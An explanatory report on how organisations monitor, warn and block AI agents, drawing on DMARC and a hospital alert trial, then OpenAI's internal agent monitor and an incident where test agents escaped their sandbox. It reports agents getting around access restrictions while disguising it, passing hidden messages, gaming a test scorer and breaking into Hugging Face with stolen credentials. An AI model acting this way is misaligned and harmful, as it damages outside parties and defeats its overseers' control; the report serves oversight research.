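# Monitoring, warning and enforcing: how people oversee AI agents

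## What it means to monitor, warn and block an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over several steps, using other software as well as producing text. For example, a chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, while an agent can also look up the order, calculate the refund and send the money. A tool call is a request the agent makes to outside software, such as to read a record, run a command or make a payment.

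Most tool calls are harmless, but a few are hard to undo. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sampled almost a million tool calls from customers' agents for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and had Claude classify them. About 80% came from agents that appeared to work under some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a person's approval. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls.

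Organisations that run agents write rules that set out which tool calls an agent may make, which it may not, and which need approval. They must also decide what happens when an agent is about to break a rule. Software can record the breach and let the action go ahead (monitor-only mode), tell a person or the agent and leave them free to proceed (warn mode), or stop the action before it takes effect (enforce mode).

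### A 900-dollar refund

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to issue refunds and caps each one at 500 dollars. A customer complains about a broken washing machine, and the agent makes a tool call to refund 900 dollars.

In monitor-only mode, the customer gets the 900 dollars. The software logs the agent, the amount and the rule, and a manager may read the entry later or not at all. If the refund was a mistake, the shop has lost the money. If it was correct because the machine cost 900 dollars, the manager can learn from the log that the cap is too low, without the customer having had to wait for the refund.

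In warn mode, the system might alert a staff member that a refund over the cap is about to go out, with a button to cancel it. It might instead alert the agent, which can lower the amount, ask for help or carry on. If there is no response, the refund still goes out.

In enforce mode, the software refuses a flagged call before it reaches the payment system. This protects the shop from wrong refunds, but it also holds up correct ones that a rule flags by mistake. A legitimate action that a rule wrongly flags or blocks is called a false positive. In monitor-only mode, false positives don't hold up refunds, but the agent's wrong refunds go through.

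These settings are older than the current generation of agents. Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software across many machines, in units called pods. In a post on security rules for pods, Kubernetes (2021) listed three modes: "enforce" rejects a pod that breaks the rule, "audit" lets it run but logs the breach, and "warn" lets it run but sends the user a message. Audit is what this account calls monitor-only. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission*, an administrator can use several modes at once at different levels of strictness. The shop could likewise block refunds above 2,000 dollars and only log those between 500 and 2,000. Kubernetes' *Enforcing Pod Security Standards* recommends turning on audit and warn at the level the administrator eventually wants to enforce, so the administrator can see which pods the rule would reject before enforcing it.

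The parallel is limited because software can check a pod's written specification before the pod runs, whereas an agent decides its next step as it goes and may take different steps the next time it does the same task.

### Checking before the action or afterwards

In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) start from that unpredictability and propose a model they call "policies on paths". They think the most consequential choice in building a checking system is whether it evaluates an action before or after the action happens. A check beforehand intercepts each proposed tool call and lets it through only after evaluating it. A check afterwards reads the logs of completed steps, so it can raise an alarm but cannot prevent those steps.

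Blocking an agent's action requires a check that runs before the action happens. Monitoring can use either such a check or logs read afterwards, but having the check in place makes it easier to start blocking later. A company whose check already sits in front of its payment system can start blocking by changing a setting, while one that only reads logs must first build a way to intercept actions. Some organisations can only read logs, because they rent an agent from a supplier that gives them no way to intercept its actions.

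An agent that can write and run code could bypass interception by writing a script that contacts the payment system directly. Kaptein and colleagues concede that their scheme works only while the agent stays inside the environment the checker controls.

Neither kind of check helps if the rule is applied to each action separately. A cap of 500 dollars per refund does not catch an agent that pays the same customer 450 dollars twice. Reading a confidential database may be fine, and so may emailing an outsider, but doing one and then the other may be a leak. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who plants text in a log to induce an agent to repeatedly restart a service. The service stays down even though the agent has permission for each restart.

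To cover such cases, Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a mathematical function:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent, with its registered purpose and owner. P is the path, the list of steps the agent has taken so far on this task, with their inputs and outputs. The proposed next action is s, and Σ is a record the organisation keeps across all its agents. The function returns the probability that carrying out s would break the policy.

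The function for the shop's cap needs only s. It returns 1 for a refund above 500 dollars and 0 otherwise. A cap on the total paid per customer also needs P, so that the function can add up earlier refunds. If a different agent made an earlier refund, only Σ contains that information. The function must be deterministic, always giving the same answer to the same inputs, so that an auditor can later reproduce the decision. Ordinary access permissions are a special case in which the function uses only the agent and the type of action. An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never refund more than 500 dollars", does not count as a policy, because it makes a breach less likely but cannot prevent one.

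An organisation usually has many policies, and the model combines their scores into the probability that the action breaks at least one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

If one policy returns 0.2 and another 0.3, v is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.44. Depending on v, the system allows the action, blocks it or "steers", which means giving the agent a hint, asking a human for approval or alerting someone responsible. The organisation sets the thresholds to get as much useful work as possible while keeping expected breaches within a fixed limit. If the only aim were to prevent breaches, the system could simply block every action.

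Multiplying in this way gives the right probability only if the policies fail independently of one another. Ten policies that each return 0.1 yield a combined score of 0.65, enough to stop an action that no single policy would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues list this build-up among their open problems. In the software that the authors' company is developing, the scores express how serious a concern is, and they are not yet real probabilities because nobody has calibrated them against actual breaches. The paper contains no experiment, but it is useful because it shows which information a given rule needs, and therefore which rules a simple check can never enforce.

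### Warning a person, warning the agent

A warning to a person works only if that person notices it in time and understands it. A warning to the agent takes almost no effort and arrives at once, but it goes to the same system that proposed the breach. If an attacker has hidden instructions in a web page or document the agent has read (a technique called prompt injection), those instructions may keep the agent from heeding the warning.

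Du and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Perplexity, tested a system that combines blocking with warnings to the agent. It takes hard limits from the user's request, such as a named email recipient or a maximum of 200 dollars per transfer, and restricts the agent to tools that similar tasks have used before. If the agent breaks one of these rules, the system blocks the tool call and tells the agent which rule it broke. The system also uses past runs of similar tasks to set softer limits on the total number of tool calls, the number that change something or contact a third party, and the amount of text processed. When a run exceeds what 95% of normal past runs needed, the system holds the call and asks the agent to reconsider. It then raises that threshold by half, so an agent that makes the call again can usually continue.

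On the hardest of four sets of simulated tasks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.7% to 16.5%, and the agent completed slightly more of its users' tasks than before. Most of the reduction came from blocking. When the researchers added the parts one at a time on a second set of tasks, the hard limits and the tool restriction cut successful attacks from 53.7% to 5.9%. Adding the requests to reconsider lowered that to 1.4%, but the share of tasks the agent finished under attack also fell, from 63.6% to 57.3%. In the telecoms portion of the hardest set, the requests made no difference to how many attacks succeeded. The researchers never tested these warnings alone, so the results support using them to supplement blocking but don't show what they would achieve without it.

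An approval prompt falls between warning and enforcing. It holds an action until a person answers yes or no. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) build their software for running agents around this prompt, and every proposed tool call gets one of three answers, "allow", "prompt" or "deny". As with a warning, a person decides, but the action doesn't go ahead if nobody responds. If the supervisor is at lunch when an agent proposes a refund, the refund goes out if it only triggers a warning but waits if it needs approval.

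### In the loop and on the loop

The same difference separates two human roles that many writers treat as one. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define a human in the loop as someone whose contribution the process needs to produce a result, and they compare this person to a gate. The supervisor who must approve the 900 dollars is in the loop. Baum and Laux compare a human on the loop to a switch, because the process runs by default and the person can stop or change it. An example is the supervisor who gets a warning and ten minutes to cancel.

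A person on the loop can watch the agent in real time, read its logs later, or set limits in advance. Someone who reads the logs later, like the manager in monitor-only mode, can change only what the agent does next time. The person who chose the 500-dollar cap is also on the loop, so a blocking rule reflects human judgement even when nobody is watching.

Neither position guarantees that the person pays attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, link it to "approval fatigue", in which users who face one approval prompt after another stop looking closely at what they approve. They also cite the irony of automation, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge named in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less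 prepared the operator is when the system fails. A supervisor who approves every refund is still a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because no refund goes through without approval, but that supervisor blocks none of them.

Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a pause button is useless to a person on the loop who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. This also matters legally, because the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

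Users seem to shift on their own from approving each step to monitoring the agent as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets these changes as a shift to active monitoring, which is plausible, but not every interruption is oversight. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive.

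### Two directions of staged rollout

"Staged rollout" can mean either of two opposite procedures. An organisation can test a rule without enforcing it while the agent acts freely, and later let the rule block actions. Or it can test an agent while people do the work and its actions have no effect, and later let the agent act. "Shadow mode" has the same double meaning. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), which describes a company's gateway to outside AI models, uses the term for new controls that run on real traffic and block nothing. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), on agents for small and medium-sized companies, uses it for an agent that handles cases alongside the existing process and has no effect outside it.

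Kaptein and colleagues recommend testing new policies in "flag-only" mode before enforcing them, and Amazon's log-only mode serves the same purpose. The test period is risky because the rule detects breaches without stopping them. The shop learns how many legitimate refunds the cap would have stopped, but not how the agent will respond to being blocked, because the test never blocks it. A blocked agent may try another way to issue the refund, such as making two payments of 450 dollars. Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can lead agents to act in ways nobody anticipated.

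During a trial, the agent only proposes amounts and staff make the payments, so its errors take up staff time but don't lose the shop money. The danger comes later, when the agent starts making payments itself and its remaining errors reach customers. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) provides "shadow", "trial" and "production" modes for managing this transition. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) broadly expected the same progression, with people in the loop now and on the loop as confidence grows.

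Evidence that an agent needs less oversight can be ambiguous. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes giving an agent autonomy one skill at a time, moving from observing, to drafting work that people review in full, to taking actions that people approve, to acting alone. The main measure is the correction rate, the share of outputs that a person had to correct. Before the agent moves up a stage, this rate must be below a fixed ceiling and lower than it was three review periods earlier, and a person must then authorise the move. The paper notes that a low correction rate may mean that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking, and it recommends periodic planted checks to tell the two apart.

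Utah is trying this path with an agent from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Under the plan described in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the agent's output in real time for the first 250 patients and retrospectively for the next 1,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when physicians were still reviewing in real time. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. That figure may be too high, because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Even if it is accurate, the physicians did not agree with about one in eleven recommended renewals. Physicians can stop such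 a renewal when they review it in real time, but by the time of a retrospective review the patient may already have the medicine.

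## Two earlier cases: email authentication and hospital drug alerts

Two systems outside AI have longer track records than any agent deployment. For more than ten years, organisations have used the email standard DMARC to tell mail servers whether to only report forged messages or also keep them out of inboxes. The settings are public, so researchers can count how many organisations have moved from reporting to blocking. Hospitals use software that warns clinicians about dangerous prescriptions. In 2006, researchers in Philadelphia began a randomised trial of an alert that was almost a block.

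### Report, quarantine or reject

Anyone can write an email that appears to come from someone else's domain, which is the part of an address after the @ sign. A fraudster can put a bank's domain in the "From" line and ask customers for their passwords. Two older techniques, SPF and DKIM, help a receiving server spot such forgeries. With SPF, the domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature. However, a message can pass either check for one domain while displaying another in the "From" line. DMARC catches such messages by requiring them to pass SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line.

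The owner also publishes a preference for what should happen to mail that fails. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current version of the standard, define three settings:

- "none": the owner states no preference, and receiving servers handle the mail as they would have done anyway.
- "quarantine": the owner considers the mail suspicious, and receiving servers typically put it in the spam folder.
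- "reject": the owner considers the mail invalid, and receiving servers refuse it.

With reports turned on, "none" is a monitor-only mode and "reject" is an enforce mode. "Quarantine" is closest to a warning because the recipient can still open the message, but someone who never checks the spam folder won't see it.

A domain owner who lists an address for reports receives summaries from participating mail servers, usually daily. The summaries show which sources sent mail under the owner's domain and whether that mail passed authentication. They are hard to read without software. Servers can also report individual failed messages, but many operators redact those reports heavily or don't send them, to protect users' privacy.

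Herr and Levine recommend starting at "none" mainly so that owners can find their own mistakes. In all but the simplest organisations, someone may have forgotten a server or not know about an outside company that sends mail on the organisation's behalf. Mail from these sources is legitimate but fails the check, so a stricter setting would produce false positives. Finding them all can take many months because some rarely send anything.

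Other false positives are outside the owner's control. When an alumni address or a mailing list forwards a message, it arrives from a server that is not on the owner's SPF list. If the list has also edited the message, the DKIM signature may no longer match. A receiving server that rejects such mail can make its own users lose their subscriptions, because the list software treats their addresses as dead. Herr and Levine therefore advise against "reject" for domains whose users may post to mailing lists. An owner who still wants to use "reject" should first spend at least a month at "none" and the same time at "quarantine", and compare what happened to the mail in the two periods.

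The standard also forbids receiving servers from rejecting a message solely because the owner's setting is "reject". Without other evidence, they should treat the message as if the setting were "quarantine". Herr and Levine concede that few operators take such precautions with forwarded mail and that their own advice is unlikely to change this.

An earlier version of the standard let owners apply a stricter setting to a percentage of failing messages. Mail servers rarely applied the percentage accurately unless it was 0 or 100, so the new version replaces it with a test flag, which owners use to ask for treatment one level milder than the published setting. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Matrix to Metrics* that percentages also weaken security, because an attacker can get around a rule that applies to only half of all forged messages by sending more of them.

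### How many domains enforce

In January 2017, only 30,594 of the million most popular domains had a valid DMARC record, according to *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018). Of those, 76% set their policy to "none", 10% to "quarantine" and 14% to "reject".

The most recent breakdown by setting is in Palisade's *State of DMARC 2026* (2026). Palisade, an email authentication company, scanned the 100,000 most popular domains in August 2026 and found 57,691 with DMARC. Of these, 36.0% were set to "none", 28.4% to "quarantine" and 35.6% to "reject".

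Scans that include less popular domains find less enforcement. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, examined the top million domains in July 2026. Fewer than half of those with DMARC applied "quarantine" or "reject" to all failing mail, and that share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) covers 1.8 million domains, of which 52.1% had a valid DMARC record in early 2026, up from 29.1% in 2023. According to DMARC Report (2026) and Eagle Country's *DMARC Adoption Surges but Most Domains Still Don't Enforce Protection* (2026), the number of enforcing domains rose from 233,249 to 411,935, but the number with a policy of "none" grew slightly faster.

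| Scan | Domains with DMARC | Share at "quarantine" or "reject" |
|---|---|---|
| Top million, January 2017 | 30,594 | 24% |
| EasyDMARC, top 1.8 million, 2023 | 523,921 | 45% |
| EasyDMARC, top 1.8 million, early 2026 | 937,931 | 44% |
| Berezin, top million, July 2026 | 458,467 | 47% |
| Palisade, top 100,000, August 2026 | 57,691 | 64% |

The scans use different lists and methods, so the two EasyDMARC rows are the safest guide to the recent trend. They suggest that many more owners now use DMARC but that the share who enforce it has hardly changed since 2023.

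The share could stay steady even while many owners tightened their settings, if newcomers kept joining at "none". To test this, Länge and colleagues checked the same 100,000 domains every day from April to December 2025. About 89% kept the same configuration throughout. At the start, 19,625 domains were at "none" and receiving reports. By the end, 1,257 of them applied at least "quarantine" to all failing mail and another 968 applied "reject", a total of about 11% in eight months. At that rate, half of the group would take nearly four years to start enforcing.

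Länge and colleagues count a domain as monitor-only if "none" applies to either the main domain or its subdomains. An owner might reject forged mail from example.com but not from support.example.com, and an attacker could invent a subdomain. This stricter definition makes their enforcement figures lower than if they had counted only the main domain's setting.

Some owners also weakened their policies. During the study, 73 domains moved from full rejection to monitoring, and 91 moved from quarantine to monitoring. Another 80 moved from monitoring to quarantine and later back. A further 185 domains without a usable record adopted quarantine and then dropped out of DMARC again. Länge and colleagues suspect these 185 left because of too many false positives, but they can't confirm this because their scans contain only the settings.

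### Why owners stay in monitor-only mode

One reason is that the large mail providers don't require a stricter policy. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that anyone sending at least 5,000 messages a day to either provider would need DMARC. The requirement took effect in 2024, and Microsoft began requiring it in May 2025. All three accept "none", although Microsoft recommends "reject". They also recommend reports but don't require them.

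Berezin found that the number of domains with DMARC jumped after the Google and Yahoo rules, but enforcement did not follow. The most common record in his data, identical across 58,064 domains, contains the setting "none" and no address for reports. Another 32,682 domains have the same record without the final semicolon. The two versions together make up about a fifth of the DMARC records he found. Chenard, who runs Palisade, likewise reports in *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* (2026) that 20.7% of domains with DMARC list no address for summary reports.

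Those owners satisfy the providers' rule, but they aren't monitoring in any useful sense because they don't collect the evidence they need to enforce safely. Of 4,069 domains that adopted DMARC during the study by Länge and colleagues, 31% began this way, at "none" without reports.

Incentives also affect adoption. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) reports on a survey sent to 4,000 email administrators. Respondents blamed slow adoption mainly on the lack of a critical mass of users. The incentive was especially weak for domains that host no email service, even though fraudsters can still forge mail from them. Domain owners also have a reason to stay at "none", because the people who receive forged mail bear much of the harm, while moving to "reject" too early may make the owner's own invoices bounce.

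The work of reading reports can be enough to keep small operators from enforcing a policy. In a comment on Berezin's article, Sean Kamath, who runs mail servers for his family, wrote that he had considered "quarantine" but feared it would make his mail delivery problems worse. He also had no time to process the reports that might have shown whether it would.

Staying below "reject" is sometimes the right decision, for example at a university whose staff post to mailing lists. But careful decisions can't explain the tens of thousands of records that give no address for reports, because an owner who had weighed the risks would want to see the reports.

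### A drug alert that was hard to override

Blocking also has drawbacks, and the Philadelphia trial measured some of them. Warfarin prevents blood clots, but patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, a pharmacist phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs for the same patient, but some went on prescribing the combination.

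In 2010, Brian Strom and his colleagues published a trial of a stronger measure, summarised in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011). At two hospitals, the team randomly assigned 985 clinicians to a new alert and 986 to the existing phone calls. Most were resident physicians, and the rest were nurse practitioners.

When a clinician in the alert group ordered the combination, the software displayed a message that it could not process the order. The clinician could get past this only by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used the second option just seven times. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop" because the way around it is deliberately inconvenient. An ordinary pop-up lets the clinician carry on, and a true hard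 stop allows no exceptions.

In the control group, the researchers counted the orders that would have triggered the alert but did not show the alert to clinicians. For this group, the new rule was in effect running in monitor-only mode, alongside the pharmacist's calls.

The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug that triggered the alert within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the alert group, compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. The odds of a reorder were 88% lower with the alert, adjusted for the type of clinician and for repeated alerts to the same person. The effect weakened after the first three months, but the groups still differed at the end.

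The ten-minute measure may understate how well the alert worked. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that 78 of the 83 reorders in the alert group were for warfarin. The alert said that a warfarin order would go through once the clinician stopped the antibiotic, so some of those 78 reorders may have come from clinicians who followed the instructions.

The trial was due to last seven months, but the university's ethics board ended it after six because treatment was delayed or missed for four patients in the alert group. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others received warfarin late, one by a day and one by three days. The researchers found no infection or clotting problem in the medical records that the delays could have caused. The alerts in that group involved only 52 patients, so about one in thirteen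 had a delay or omission.

At first, the same board had the opposite concern. Its members were so sure the alert would work that they questioned whether it was ethical to withhold it from the control group. They approved the trial on condition that the researchers check for unintended effects every month, and those checks uncovered the four cases.

Nobody knows whether the alert did more good than harm overall. Strom and Schinnar point out that finding out would require reviewing the patients who received both drugs to see how many had bled. Penn Medicine says about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, including some with HIV who needed them. After the trial, the hospitals relied on the pharmacist's call.

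### Alerts that clinicians can easily override

The trial compared a near-block with a phone call, so it does not show how the near-block would have performed against an ordinary pop-up. Strom and Schinnar note that clinicians tend to ignore most pop-up alerts. Overriding an alert can be the right decision, since many alerts warn about risks that the clinician has already considered.

Even so, alerts seem to improve prescribing. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 reported a benefit. Randomised trials, the stronger design, found a benefit less often (8 of 13) than studies with weaker methods (50 of 56), such as comparing prescriptions before and after a hospital introduced an alert. Only 12 of those 56 accounted for seasonal changes. Few studies of either kind measured what happened to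 patients, and seven of those that did found an improvement.

The review separates alerts that interrupt the clinician and require a response from passive ones that only appear on the screen. All four studies that used only passive alerts reported better prescribing, but none was a randomised trial. Eight of the 12 randomised trials of interrupting alerts found a benefit. This doesn't settle whether blocking works better than warning, because an interrupting alert can be either a pop-up that disappears with a click or a near-block like the one in Philadelphia.

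According to TechTarget, reviewers who looked at hard stops in another review concluded that they have an important role but that hospitals need more research on when to use them. Clinicians accepted hard stops well in some studies, and researchers in one study attributed this to how rarely the stops appeared. The reviewers also urged hospitals to assess possible harms and involve clinicians in the design. That advice fits the Philadelphia trial, in which even a block on a single, well-understood drug combination affected patients who needed treatment.

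### What carries over to AI agents

DMARC supports the case for monitoring before blocking, because its reports can reveal legitimate mail that domain owners didn't know about. How long to monitor depends on how often legitimate exceptions occur. For example, a shop that monitors refunds only in spring will miss the returns that follow Christmas.

The adoption figures also suggest that many companies will leave rules in monitor-only mode unless something pushes them to decide whether to enforce them. Monitoring causes no visible trouble, so nobody has an urgent reason to end it. If a customer or regulator only requires a company to log breaches, some companies will probably keep logs that nobody reads, just as many domain owners have DMARC but receive no reports. Naming someone to read the log and setting a date for the decision might help, but the DMARC studies do not test either.

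Email is a poor guide to what AI agents will do after blocking starts. A mail server sends the same messages whichever setting the domain owner chooses, so reports collected at "none" are a good forecast of what "reject" would stop. An agent may change its behaviour once a rule blocks it, which makes logs collected before blocking less reliable as a forecast.

People found ways around DMARC. Mailing-list software now changes the "From" line so that forwarded messages pass the check. Herr and Levine call such workarounds far from ideal but firmly established. DMARC also doesn't stop fraudsters from registering a domain that looks like the real one or putting a false name beside their own address. An AI agent could look for a workaround by itself, during the same task in which it was blocked.

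The hospital trial shows a different gap in monitor-only evidence, which cannot reveal the delays that blocking causes. The researchers could count 148 orders in the control group that would have triggered the alert, but the alert did not hold those orders up, so they could not show what delays it would cause. A company that starts enforcing a rule should therefore check which tasks its agents abandon or finish late. The shop, for example, would look for customers who were owed 900 dollars and never received it. The company should also give someone the authority to turn the rule off, as the ethics board had in the trial.

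Clinicians also differ from agents in ways that affect how an override should work. A clinician may know something about the patient that the software doesn't, and is professionally responsible for the decision. The Philadelphia clinicians rarely used the option of entering an accepted reason. An agent that learned which reason the software accepts could enter it every time, true or not, and an attacker could tell it to do so through hidden instructions. A call to the pharmacist is the better model for agents because a person outside the task has to agree, although approval fatigue can weaken that check too.

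## Monitoring after the fact at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic use agents in their own work, mainly to write code and test new models. Both companies log what these agents do, and in 2026 both published accounts of what they found in the logs and when. In several cases, the logs had recorded an agent acting against an outside organisation days or months before anyone at the company knew.

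### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

OpenAI's coding agents can use some of the company's internal systems and read the documentation and code of its safeguards. OpenAI has a particular reason to monitor these agents because they could try to change those safeguards. The company described its monitoring system in March 2026, after five months of use. Tarre (2026) summarises the results in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*.

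When an agent's session ends, a second model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the full record, including the user's messages, the agent's replies, its tool calls and their results, and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out as it works. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, the monitor assigns the session a category and a severity level, and alerts staff if something looks wrong. Staff see only the sessions the monitor flags, which OpenAI considers a protection for its employees' privacy. The system covers about 99.9% of the coding agents' traffic, and the rest comes mainly from custom or local set-ups.

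This is a monitor-only system, because the monitor reads each session only after it ends. OpenAI says a shorter delay would make the system more useful for security and could eventually let it check actions before they happen.

In five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 of them, or fewer than one in 10,000, triggered a moderate-severity alert. Many of those came from staff deliberately provoking agents to misbehave. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where an agent secretly pursues its own aims.

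The agents' most common fault was trying too hard to finish a task. In one case, an agent that was refused access tried several ways around the restriction and disguised what it was doing before settling on a method the rules allowed. OpenAI found that its own standing instructions to the agent had encouraged this, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. Monitoring after the fact works well for this kind of repair because OpenAI could correct the instructions at any time, and the correction would improve every later session.

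### A model that checks its own kind

Critics of the system objected that if OpenAI's models had hidden aims, a monitor built from one of those models might share the aims and not report them. An OpenAI researcher who works on the system agreed that this is a concern and said the company needs to measure collusion. For now, the researcher favours using the most powerful models as monitors, partly because the main fault found so far is an obsession with completing the task or appearing to. OpenAI also has several monitors, including older models, check every session.

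Using several models helps if they have different weaknesses. The rest of the reply is a little circular, because the evidence that agents have no hidden aims comes largely from the monitor whose reliability is in question. The researcher's other argument is stronger. Current models seem unable to control what appears in their chains of thought, so an agent that planned to deceive the monitor would probably reveal the plan in text the monitor reads. That argument holds only while models keep reasoning openly.

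An investigation in the summer of 2026 offers some evidence about using models to judge similar models. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 records of OpenAI agents that had misbehaved. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Most records were too long for a person to read, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. Some of the misbehaving agents ran on the same model.

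They did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they worried that its summaries were too charitable. A monitor that accepts an agent's excuses can therefore miss misconduct without colluding.

### Why agreement with employees does not measure missed cases

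According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged every session that employees had reported separately, as well as others that nobody had reported. This suggests that the monitor is at least as good as relying on employee reports, but it does not show what share of all misconduct the monitor catches.

The monitor's success rate on misconduct that employees reported probably overstates its success rate overall, because the reports are not a random sample of all misconduct. People report what they notice, and they are most likely to notice blatant cases, which are also the easiest for a monitor to catch.

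Suppose agents misbehave in 100 sessions, blatantly in 20 and subtly in 80. Employees report ten of the blatant cases and none of the subtle ones. The monitor catches all 20 blatant cases and eight of the subtle ones. It has flagged every session that employees reported and 18 more, but missed 72 of the 100.

To estimate how many cases its monitor misses, a company needs to know the right answers in advance. It can, for example, plant misconduct in the traffic and count how much of it the monitor finds. OpenAI has run one such test, in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes. The monitor performed perfectly, but the company notes that the test is easier in several respects than real work. OpenAI also acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misconduct in ordinary traffic. The monitor raised no alerts at the highest level, meaning it found no scheming,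 but this is weaker evidence that no scheming occurred than it would be if OpenAI knew the miss rate.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can use a known flaw to attack software. OpenAI ran the test in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with cyberattacks. Most of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release.

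The monitor described in March did not prevent the break-in. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI explains that its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused more on employees' use of coding agents than on research work such as training and testing. The 99.9% figure was a share of coding traffic, which did not include the agents involved in the break-in.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed among themselves. Agents that could not solve a task looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents that used this message board in July, and about 700 that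 joined the attack. The agents' main motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They recognised that their actions were out of bounds.

OpenAI's systems recorded much of this as it happened, and staff received warnings two weeks before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package store | A security tool raised an alert, and staff let the test continue |
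| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet and set up a new message board | Staff had fixed the known weaknesses and restarted the tests |
| 10 July | Found login credentials for Hugging Face that users had exposed online | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and copied private data and code | Nothing |
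| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | Staff linked the agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

The first warning had come even earlier, in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, the staff who investigated the alert correctly traced it to the test and saw that agents were using the package store to pass messages. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop. When the store failed a week later, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They repaired the weaknesses the agents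 had used, but the agents found others within days of the restart.

OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. Hugging Face noticed first. OpenAI discovered the attack after it was over, through an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems. By then, almost eight days had passed since the agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server.

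Even after that alert, staff took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. While staff investigated, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets belonging to OpenAI, took over the machine running the package store and created a new administrator account.

### What OpenAI blocked afterwards

OpenAI's first measures were broad. On 20 July, it blocked ExploitGym from running, cut most of the research environment's connections to the internet and barred agents there from the package store, which it later removed. By 23 July, it reported having shut down all work with the family of models involved, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. It has since allowed some models to run again, case by case and under tighter restrictions.

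OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of chains of thought to training and testing, and aims to cover every task in which a model can use tools. It wants to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, the system pages someone at any hour. If on-call staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

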